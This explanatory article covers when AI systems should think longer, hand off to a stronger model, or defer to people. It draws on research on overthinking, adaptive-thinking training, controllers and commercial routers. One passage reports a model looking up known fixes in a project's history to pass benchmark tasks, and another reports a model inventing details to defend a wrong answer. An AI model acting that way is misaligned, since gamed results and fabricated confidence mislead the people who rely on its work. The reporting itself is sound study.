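With the same costs of $20 and $2, the program should reject any case where its chance of being right is below 90%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which a rejection costs 0.2 times as much as an error, so the program should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both exceed 0.8 and lead to the same decision, so the program only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on.

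Confidence is also enough if *s* is below 1 but the same for every question. If deliberation is always right 95% of the time, the threshold just moves from 90% to 85%. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a looser condition, which is that ranking cases by *f* must put them in the same order as ranking them by *f* − *s*. They describe three situations in which a confidence trigger can fail:

- **The second model is a specialist.** If it is excellent at tax law and poor at everything else, a confidence trigger will send it medical questions that the first model would have answered better.
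- **Some cases are unpredictable.** If the recorded answers to some questions are random, both models do no better than chance. The first model's low confidence then triggers a second attempt that can't help.
- **The questions change.** Confidence that was informative on the training data may be misleading on new data.

Errors in the estimates are a problem even when *s* = 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the program's probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A program overconfident about one category could then have a stricter threshold for it.

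### The value of computation

Computer scientists reached the general rule by treating thinking as a kind of action. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 proposed choosing each step of reasoning by its expected value. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. Deliberation is worthwhile when this value, (*s* − *f*)*L* − *c* in the symbols used here, is positive.

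A computation can also be valuable because it makes later ones possible. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20. Setting up an equation costs $1 and leaves the answer unchanged, while solving it costs another $1 and raises the chance of being right from 60% to 95%. A system that looked only one step ahead would never set up the equation, because that step loses $1 by itself. Together, the two steps cost $2 and reduce the expected loss from a wrong answer by $7.

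Psychologists have a similar theory of mental effort in people, called the *expected value of control*. According to *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, Shenhav and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people decide how much control to exert over their thinking by weighing its expected rewards against the effort it takes. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that the theory assigns much of this weighing to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes.

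*Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies that support the theory. People performed best when they expected both a large reward and a strong link between their effort and getting it. The reward corresponds to *L*, and the link between effort and success corresponds to *s* − *f*. Someone who thinks that effort won't help has little reason to make it, however large the reward.

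The same comparison can determine how much to deliberate. On *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks for AI agents, raising Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum effort increased its success rate from 35.0% to 50.6% and its cost from $10.47 to $19.21 per task. Paying $8.74 more per task for another 15.6 percentage points makes sense if a success is worth more than about $56. Each percentage point gained took about 6,400 extra output tokens when going from low to medium effort, and about 17,200 when going from high to maximum.

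### The cost of estimating the benefit

A system can find *s* most reliably by deliberating, but it needs *s* to decide whether to deliberate. A quicker estimate also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make that estimate. Taken literally, the rule leads to an infinite regress.

There is a limit to how much an estimate of *s* can be worth. Suppose half of a system's questions are like the obscure date and half are like the long calculation. Compared with never deliberating, always deliberating gains $5 on each calculation and loses $1.60 on each date, for an average gain of $1.70 per question. Deliberating only on the calculations would gain an average of $2.50. Even a perfect estimate of *s* is therefore worth at most 80 cents per question, and an estimator that costs more than that isn't worth running. The designer can end the regress by working this out once from past cases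 and applying the result to thousands of new ones.

*s* is hard to estimate well. *MetaCtrl* (2026) observes that a question alone gives only limited evidence of how much computation a model will need. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from a task's description, and the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

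An outside check makes the estimate less important. If a program fails its tests, *f* falls to about zero, and even a modest chance of fixing it may justify another attempt. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) describes a design called SOFAI, in which a slow solver runs only if its expected improvement justifies the extra resources it uses. The paper's own robot planner uses a simpler rule, running the slow solver if the fast solver's path fails to reach the goal without a collision and enough time remains.

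### How much does longer reasoning help?

The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific experiments, varied reasoning effort on 66 tasks under a preregistered plan. Scores rose steeply with effort for the Claude 5.5 models but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored low.

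The benefit of deliberation also depends on the task. *GIM* (2026) placed each model on an ability scale at several thinking levels. Logical reasoning improved by 0.31 points from low to medium thinking and by another 0.26 from medium to high. Performance on spatial and intuitive tasks improved by 0.42 points from low to medium but by only about 0.12 from medium to high. Performance on world knowledge questions also improved little from medium to high.

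Longer reasoning helps least when the model lacks the information it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 questions about images. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold and raised its score from 2 correct answers (2.4%) to 9 (10.6%). Spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its accuracy. As with other visual questions, the models failed to extract the right details from the images. A perfect error detector would have escalated nearly all of these questions, but the extra reasoning would rarely have corrected the answer.

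Deliberation can be expensive even when there is nothing to gain. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science, software and command-line tasks. On the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

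Users' waiting time can also add more to *c* than computation does. Sun and colleagues valued this time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6-terra on command-line tasks at every setting they compared. This assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so the figure is closer to an upper limit for tasks that run in the background.

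Benchmarks can exaggerate the benefit of effort. In one software benchmark, the project's history contained the correct fix for some tasks. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A company that estimated *s* from the original benchmark would overestimate how much deliberation helps on problems with no answer to look up.

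### Gains that hide losses

The difference *s* − *f* is a net figure. It equals the share of answers that deliberation corrects minus the share that it spoils. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* measured both by giving five sizes of the Qwen3 model the same trivia questions with thinking off and on:

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
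|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking made nearly two right answers wrong for every three wrong answers it corrected. Using thinking only where it would correct the answer could raise accuracy across all questions by 11.7 percentage points instead of 4.2, and would require thinking on only about one question in nine.

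Some of these changes are probably random, since two direct answers to the same question would sometimes disagree too. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem when they raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on command-line tasks. The model solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per setting. When they ran another benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

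*Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and its evidence is similarly weak. Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. Those scores would fit 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, in which case the decline from low to extra-high is a difference of only two challenges. OpenAI's models scored best at their highest setting on the same benchmark.

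### How reasoning makes an answer worse

Stronger evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse comes from tasks designed to produce that effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on questions with probabilities and about 80% on questions with code.

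The models' reasoning suggests that they were distracted. They tried to use every detail in the question, and sometimes considered the simple answer before going back to the irrelevant details. Familiar wording had a similar effect. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognized the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognize.

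Longer reasoning can also replace a sensible assumption with a worse one. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades from their habits, it at first relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it some students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

On logic puzzles, the longest responses tested too many hypotheses and kept second-guessing sound deductions. That evidence is weaker because Gema and colleagues compared longer and shorter responses produced without instructions about length. A model may write more when it tries to fix a mistake, so the mistake could cause the extra length. When they set the amount of reasoning themselves, the results on these puzzles were mixed. They found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the harm is specific to certain tasks.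 All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

A model can also *drift* away from a correct answer when it deliberates. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, Qwen3 correctly answered "Australia" without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Reasoning that drifted in this way often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that the model could recall the fact but reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

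Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured drift by cutting off a model's reasoning after each step and making it answer. They compared three policies for Qwen3:

| | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Full reasoning | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Stopping at the first right answer | 77.9% | 91.7% |

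No real system could use the third policy, because deciding when to stop requires the answer key. The policy also counts lucky guesses as correct. The science questions are multiple choice, and a model that reasons for 125 steps has many chances to briefly land on the right option. Luck is a less likely explanation for the mathematics questions, which have no answer options. In the paper's tests with images, drift was also more common on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

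Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify the causes of 4,842 cases of drift on questions with images. Most came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and few came from arithmetic errors. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then looked at the picture again, misread it and changed its answer to five.

Simply stopping sooner does not prevent a model from drifting away from a right answer. In one experiment, ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps made it 70% shorter, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of cases that reached the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Early stopping can leave a model with a mistake that it would have corrected. Still, most unnecessary reasoning seems wasteful rather than harmful. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*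 (2026) tested six models and found that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged.

Reasoning may also make a model defend a wrong answer, as it does with people. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low reasoning effort, but at high effort it guessed "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year.

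The timing of these errors fits that explanation. At low effort, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning on average, compared with 17% at high effort. Most of the additional reasoning at high effort came after the model had thought of the wrong answer. The wrong answer did not appear after fewer tokens, though, because the reasoning was more than eight times as long.

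Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning adds little on such questions. If a fact follows no pattern, thinking can't produce information about it that the model doesn't already have. Thinking can still help a model recall something that its direct answer missed, which would explain the gains on trivia, but it stops helping once the model has recalled what it can.

Many of the new errors, including 95% of those gpt-oss-20b made on one set of questions, came from questions the model had previously declined to answer. The escalation rule needs a small change to cover such cases, because "I don't know" usually does less harm than a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and "I don't know" costs $5. Declining ten questions costs $50. If the model thinks longer, answers all ten and gets three right, its accuracy rises from 0% to 30%, but the cost rises to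 $140.

### When errors are rare and grave

The more an error costs, the less deliberation has to improve accuracy to be worthwhile. When *c* is $2, the chance of being right has to rise by more than 10 percentage points if an error costs $20, but by more than only 0.1 points if it costs $2,000. Even the question about the obscure date, where deliberation adds 2 points, is worth escalating if an error costs more than $100.

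Models don't seem to adjust their reasoning to the stakes by themselves. Fan and colleagues gave seven open-weight models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single limit on total reasoning. Each question was visibly marked as worth between 1 and 15 points. The correlation between a question's value and the reasoning it received was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. Position mattered much more, with later questions receiving less reasoning on the 20-question exams (a correlation of −0.48). When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it toward the valuable questions. Models may respond more to a medical emergency than to exam points, but these results give designers good reason to build the stakes into the trigger for deliberation.

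A system that ignores stakes can look efficient and still fail badly. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests, and each deliberation costs $2:

| | Routine requests | Grave requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 |
| Loss from an error | $5 | $100,000 |
| *f* | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| *s* | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Expected saving per deliberation | $0.40 | $900 |

If the company can afford 1,000 deliberations and wants the highest accuracy, it should spend them all on routine requests, where deliberation raises the chance of a correct answer by 8 points, compared with 0.9 points on grave requests. This prevents about 80 errors and raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points, but it costs $2,000 and saves only $400. Deliberating on the 100 grave requests would cost $200 and save an expected $90,000. It would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.01 points, so a company that tracked only average accuracy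 would miss the benefit.

The benefit is also hard to measure. At these rates, 100 grave requests produce on average about one error without deliberation and 0.1 with it, so many batches of 100 would contain no errors either way. To see the difference clearly, the company would need roughly a thousand grave cases, or about 100,000 requests in total, and until then its estimate of *s* − *f* is mostly a guess.

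A rule that includes the stakes can still fail when the model is overconfident. If the model estimates *f* at 99.999% for a grave request when the true figure is 99%, deliberation appears to save at most $1, so the rule keeps the fast answer. Always deliberating on the 100 grave requests avoids this error and costs $200.

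## How do working systems decide when to think?

The cost rule compares the chance that a fast answer is right with the chance that a deliberated one would be. A working system rarely has either figure for a new request, so it uses a rougher signal. Engineers have settled on three main designs: the model chooses its own mode, a router chooses before any answer exists, or the model starts with a fast answer and switches to deliberation if a trigger fires.

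### Three designs

*HRBench* includes a version of each design that needs no training. In self-selection, a system prompt tells the model to judge how hard a problem is, then leave its thinking block empty for a simple problem, make brief notes for a medium one, or reason step by step through a hard one. Choosing takes almost no extra computation because the model does it as it begins to write, but this means it must judge the difficulty before working on the problem.

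Routing chooses the thinking mode in a separate step before the question is answered. The model first receives the question in direct mode, along with a list of available modes, and has up to 256 tokens to name one. For the Qwen models, the options are full thinking, no thinking, or thinking with a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The system then runs the question in the chosen mode, or uses full thinking if it can't parse the router's reply. In this version the model acts as its own router, but a small classifier can do the same job.

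In the third design, the model writes a complete direct answer, and a program checks it for signs that it may be wrong. One version looks for phrases such as "hold on" or "that doesn't seem right". Another computes the entropy at each token, scaled from 0 to 1, and fires if at least three tokens, or more than 5% of them, exceed a threshold (0.10 for the Qwen models). If the trigger fires, the system discards the answer and starts again with thinking on. This is the only one of the three designs that can use evidence from the fast answer, but the system must run both passes for every question it switches to thinking.

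### How the designs compare

*HRBench*, published in May 2026, compares the designs on six models and five benchmarks: two of mathematics, one of graduate-level science and two of programming. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per response:

| | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Science | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Printed average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
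| Always think | 85.0 | 70.0 | 54.5 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 40.9 | 16.4k |
| Never think | 86.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 42.4 | 5.5k |
| Self-selection | 85.4 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 47.6 | 12.4k |
| Router | 85.8 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 44.1 | 14.3k |
| Entropy trigger | 84.8 | 63.3 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 21.2k |

The printed averages are all about 10 points too low. For example, the five scores for always thinking average 50.9%, not 40.9%. The error is the same in every row, so it hardly affects the gaps between methods.

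Always thinking scored lowest overall, which is odd for a model trained to reason. Its whole deficit came from the two programming benchmarks, where it averaged about 23%, compared with 34% for never thinking. On the other three benchmarks, it beat never thinking by more than 5 points.

Token limits probably explain much of this. *HRBench* cut off every response at 32,768 tokens, and a model still thinking at that point had not written a program to test. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit, but the results of another of its methods strongly suggest that many did. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, which leaves room for an answer, the same model scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench and 35.2% on Codeforces. This method used only slightly more tokens on these two benchmarks than always thinking did, and scores on the other three hardly changed. The poor result for always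 thinking is therefore weak evidence that thinking makes programs worse.

The entropy trigger's score probably didn't come from good timing. Answering every question in both modes would take 5.5k + 16.4k = 21.9k tokens on average, and the trigger used 21.2k, so it must have fired on nearly every question. On AIME, it fired on all 30. Three uncertain tokens are hard to avoid in an answer thousands of tokens long. *HRBench* had the model pick the most probable token each time, so thinking about nearly every question should have produced nearly the same answers as always thinking. But the trigger scored twice as high on LiveCodeBench, so something other than the choice of when to think must have differed between the two runs.

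Self-selection has the best result here, with higher accuracy than always thinking and 24% fewer tokens. The ranking changes on other models, though. Each cell below gives the printed average accuracy, which may have the same error as before, and the tokens used:

| | Qwen3.5-2B | gpt-oss-20B | Seed-OSS-36B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 11.8 (26.6k) | 36.4 (19.7k) | 51.5 (13.5k) | 67.4 (3.2k) | 73.9 (8.9k) |
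| Never think | 18.7 (14.0k) | 24.5 (0.8k) | 27.0 (0.9k) | 63.7 (1.7k) | 72.3 (2.4k) |
| Self-selection | 13.2 (29.2k) | 32.9 (4.0k) | 46.3 (8.2k) | 74.7 (3.3k) | 80.8 (7.4k) |
| Router | 14.0 (24.7k) | 29.2 (9.1k) | 39.2 (7.4k) | 68.9 (2.7k) | 77.8 (7.4k) |
| Entropy trigger | 14.1 (35.3k) | 36.8 (20.4k) | 43.9 (10.0k) | 75.8 (4.2k) | 74.5 (10.3k) |

Self-selection also does best on Kimi-K2.5, but the entropy trigger is slightly ahead on gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V3.1. On Seed-OSS-36B, always thinking beats all three designs. On the smallest model, never thinking beats all three, and self-selection uses more tokens than always thinking.

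The router saved tokens on all six models, but it lost 7 points of accuracy on gpt-oss-20B and 12 on Seed-OSS-36B. This is partly because never thinking scores 12 and 24 points below always thinking on these two models, so a question that wrongly skips thinking is likely to be answered incorrectly. On the other four, the two fixed modes score much closer together or never thinking scores higher, so a wrong choice matters less.

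Routing also can't help when both modes fail. On the science questions, the Qwen3.5-9B router chose thinking 93% of the time and still scored slightly lower than thinking every time. *HRBench* attributes this to questions that the model couldn't answer in either mode.

### Training a model to choose

A prompt can only draw on what a model already knows about its own abilities. Reinforcement learning can teach it more, by letting it try each question several times and making the better attempts more likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, began with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, it did about as well without thinking. They then trained models to skip thinking whenever this would not hurt accuracy, by adding a small bonus, δ, for skipping:

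score = *R* + δ × (1 if the model skipped thinking, otherwise 0) − *R*₀

*R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*₀ is the original model's average result on the same question. Training then favors a direct answer only when

accuracy without thinking + δ > accuracy with thinking,

and when the left side also exceeds *R*₀. Suppose δ is 0.05. If a model gets a question right 92% of the time directly and 95% of the time with thinking, it should learn to answer directly. If the figures are 60% and 95%, it should learn to think. The bonus does the work of *c*/*L* in the cost rule, since it sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid thinking.

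On three sets of mathematics problems, this training shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Some of that gain may come from practice on the 40,000 mathematics problems used in training, rather than from better choices about when to think. When *HRBench* tested AdaptThink on Qwen3.5-9B with its own mix of tasks, responses were only 21% shorter.

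Such training can collapse, leaving a model that always thinks or never does. One cause is that a reasoning model starts out thinking about everything, so it never skips thinking and training has no chance to reward skipping. Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing the first token of each training attempt. Half the attempts began with the marker that ends the thinking block, and the other half with a word such as "Alright" that usually opens a long train of thought.

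Training can also collapse in the other direction, toward never thinking. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) first taught a model for reading documents to answer in both modes, then applied a standard training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. The model soon stopped thinking, even on hard questions. They attribute this to the way GRPO spreads a reward over the tokens of a response. If a right answer earns 1 point, each token gets 0.02 in a response of 50 tokens but only 0.0002 in one of 5,000, so training reinforces the short response more strongly. To fix this, they reward the token that selects the mode separately from the rest of the response. This reward favors an even split between modes early in training and a confident choice later.

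Once a model mostly uses one mode, it gets little evidence about the other. In an example from *AdaThinking-E*, a model answers a question 16 times and thinks first on 15 of them. It gets 13 of those 15 right (87%), and its single direct answer is also right (100%). Comparing only these percentages would push the model toward direct answers based on one attempt. When both modes are this accurate, *AdaThinking-E* instead nudges the model toward the mode it already uses more often, which here is thinking.

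Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-Reasoner*, published in July, treat thinking as a tool that the model may call, much as an agent calls a search engine. The model either answers at once or writes a call to the thinking tool. In the second case, the system replies with an instruction to reason before answering. The decision is then a visible action that training can reward, and two corrections keep it from collapsing:

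- After each batch, a controller compares how often the model used each mode and how accurate each was. If the better mode is underused, or one mode has nearly disappeared, the controller reduces the reward for the other mode in the next batch.
- For each question, the model also answers several times in each mode. If thinking clearly helps, the model earns extra reward for calling the tool. If direct answers are reliable and thinking does worse, it earns extra for answering directly. Otherwise neither choice earns anything extra.

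Fang and colleagues trained two sizes of a Qwen model that takes images and text, and tested them on 11 tasks:

| | Overall score | Mathematics | General tasks | Inputs with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, always think | 70.7 | 71.9 | 64.8 | 100% |
| 4B, never think | 65.0 | 43.4 | 64.1 | 0% |
| 4B, Switch-Reasoner | 71.6 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 52% |
| 8B, always think | 71.9 | 73.6 | 66.2 | 100% |
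| 8B, never think | 65.8 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 0% |
| 8B, Switch-Reasoner | 72.2 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 38% |

Training clearly reduced how often the models thought before answering, to half the inputs or fewer, with no loss in overall score. The gains in overall score are under 1 point, which is small given that scores varied by up to about half a point between the last three checks. Scores on mathematics, the category where thinking helps most, fell by nearly 5 points, a loss that the overall average obscures. The models may have skipped thinking on problems that needed it, or they may reason less well because they had less practice.

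### SOFAI's controller

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", puts the decision in a separate controller, which its designers call metacognitive. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) sets out the architecture. Its fast solvers learn from experience, and its slow solvers usually work by explicit rules and search. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) gives the clearest account of how the controller chooses between them:

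1. A fast solver proposes a solution and reports its confidence, which usually depends on how much experience it has with such problems.
2. If the confidence is high enough, the controller accepts the solution.
3. If not, the controller estimates how much better the slow solver's solution would be. It runs the slow solver only if the expected gain outweighs the extra cost.

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) lists the factors in the controller's last step: the available time and computation, how much of them the slow solver would need, and the expected reward from each solver. The controller doesn't assume that the slow solver is better, and with enough experience the fast one may handle some tasks best.

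Of the designs in this section, SOFAI comes closest to the cost rule. It also limits the computation needed to apply the rule, because the controller estimates the benefit of deliberation only for doubtful cases. But the controller accepts a confident wrong answer at step 2, before it considers the slow solver. Yan and colleagues' robot planner avoids this by checking the fast solver's path instead of trusting its confidence. This works well for planning, where a program can check a solution quickly, but few questions that people ask a chatbot can be checked this way.

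Later versions do more than choose a solver. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) adds feedback for a solver after a failed attempt, and a memory of similar problems the system has already solved. In the planner by Yan and colleagues, each problem the slow solver solves becomes training data for the fast one. The system should therefore use the slow solver less often over time, much as people who practice a rule come to apply it without thinking.

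### Deferring single steps of a long task

An agent working on a long task can decide at every step whether to escalate. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small model that acts by default with a large one that takes over doubtful steps. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the system computes the perplexity of the action's tokens. If the perplexity is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

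The researchers first tested where to measure the uncertainty. They had GPT-5.2 mark 2,411 steps as sensible or not, and compared three measures based on token probabilities. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 when they applied the measures to the action, and 0.60 to 0.68 when they applied them to the reasoning before it. They then used 100 practice episodes to find a threshold at which the system would call the large model about five times per episode.

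The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3-80B, the small model, deferred about 15% of the steps to GPT-5.2, the large one. Together they completed 80.8% of 400 tasks and cost $16.25 to run. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3% and cost about $45.

The result is stronger evidence for pairing the models than for the trigger. When Piatrashyn and colleagues deferred steps at random, at the same planned rate, the pair still completed 77.0% of the tasks and cost $14.15. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the trigger's advantage over random deferral. An occasional action from a better model may be enough to get a stuck agent moving again, regardless of when that action comes. Similarly, in the System Switch study, a fixed command to explore did about as well as calling the reasoning model.

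On MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the pair succeeded less often than the large model alone. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99.0% of episodes, the pair in 95.0%, the pair with random deferral in 93.0% and Qwen3-80B alone in 85.5%.

On ALFWorld, the trigger fired mostly late in an episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain the longer it continues on a wrong path. Late help can still rescue a household task, since the agent can usually walk back and try another cupboard. It would be much less useful where an early mistake, such as deleting a file, is permanent.

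### Watching the slow model think

A system can also keep monitoring after deliberation starts. In SOMA, which Qian and colleagues introduced in October 2026, a fast model monitors a slow model's reasoning and can interrupt it. The researchers tested this on two problems: rechecking a settled answer, and trying to answer a question after detecting that the question lacks necessary information. At each check, the fast model estimates the probability, *p*, that the reasoning shows the problem.

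A controller adds up the evidence in a running score, *S*, which starts at 0:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

A probability above 50% raises the score and one below 50% lowers it, but never below 0. The first time the score rises above 0, the controller inserts a reminder for the slow model to consider whether its recent checks are useful, and resets the score. If the score later reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning and makes the model answer, or say that the question can't be answered. With a threshold of 4, for example, three estimates of 80% after the reminder are enough, because each adds 1.39. One high estimate followed by several low ones has no further effect.

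Qian and colleagues tested SOMA on two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. For rechecking, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 36% and a distilled Llama model's by 16%, while average accuracy stayed about the same. The full saving is smaller because these figures exclude the fast model's calls. The researchers did not measure waiting time.

The results on unanswerable questions involve a trade-off:

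| | Declined unanswerable questions | Wrongly declined answerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with SOMA | 87.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama-8B alone | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-8B with SOMA | 59.4% | 4.8% |

Reminders alone barely changed how often the models declined unanswerable questions. On a smaller set, Qwen3-8B declined 72% without SOMA, 74% with reminders only and 92% when the controller could also end the reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-8B immediately identified that a question was missing a term, but continued for 6,148 tokens and answered by assuming a value. With SOMA, it declined after 1,392 tokens. The model's monitoring had detected the problem but its control had not stopped the reasoning, so pointing out the problem again did little.

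### Automatic thinking in commercial products

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's announcement, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals including how often users switched models by hand and which responses they preferred.

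The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made the model seem "way dumber". Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Routing did get more people to use reasoning models. Altman reported that the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%. But in December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dropped the router for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model unless they asked for more thinking.

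The large developers have also trained models to decide when to think. OpenAI's November 2025 announcement of GPT-5.1 Instant describes a fast model that can decide to think before answering a harder question. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 describes thinking as dynamic by default, with a setting that limits its depth. Anthropic introduced its version, adaptive thinking, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the high effort setting, Claude almost always thinks, while at lower settings it may skip thinking on simple requests.

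Some users complain that systems which decide automatically when to think do too little of it on non-technical work. A request for help with a difficult letter to a relative contains no equations or code, so it can look easy even if a careful answer would be much better than a quick one. Training could produce this bias. Both AdaptThink and the trained methods in *HRBench* learned from mathematics problems, because a program can mark the answers. It is much harder to measure whether more thought improved a letter, so a model may get little reward for thinking about one. Commercial developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether this happens in their products.

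Companies that sell access to many models offer routers too. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released its Auto Router as a public beta in October 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and the system uses these scores to pick a model. Scoring ambiguity and stakes separately from complexity could help with the letter, which is simple only in the technical sense.

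In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. Suppose Opus 5.5 costs 90 cents per task and the router 30 cents. Over 100 tasks, the router saves $60 and fails ten more times, so it is the better choice only if each extra failure costs less than $6.

InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how the router keeps track of stakes in a long agent session. An agent might spend an hour preparing to delete old customer records and then receive the message "yes, go ahead". That message looks simple on its own, so the router has to use earlier messages to judge the stakes.

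Router companies mostly advertise savings. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists several products for programmers, including Factory Router, with claimed savings of 20–25%, and Not Diamond, with claimed savings of about 30%. But a customer can save that much by sending a random share of its requests to a cheaper model, so the savings alone don't show that a router chooses well.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two routers with a control that cost the same but shuffled which requests went to which model. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many models, tested its own routers on three Gemini models at different prices. One router chose a model from the meaning of the request, and the other used a rule-based complexity score. Both cost about 58% less than always using the most expensive model. The meaning-based router got 82 of 90 test questions exactly right, which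 was significantly better than the control. The rule-based router got 71 right, which was not significantly better.

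## When should the next step be a person?

The decision to involve a person should depend on how uncertain the model is about its answer, whether the person is likely to do better, and whether they have time to try.

### Who is more likely to be right?

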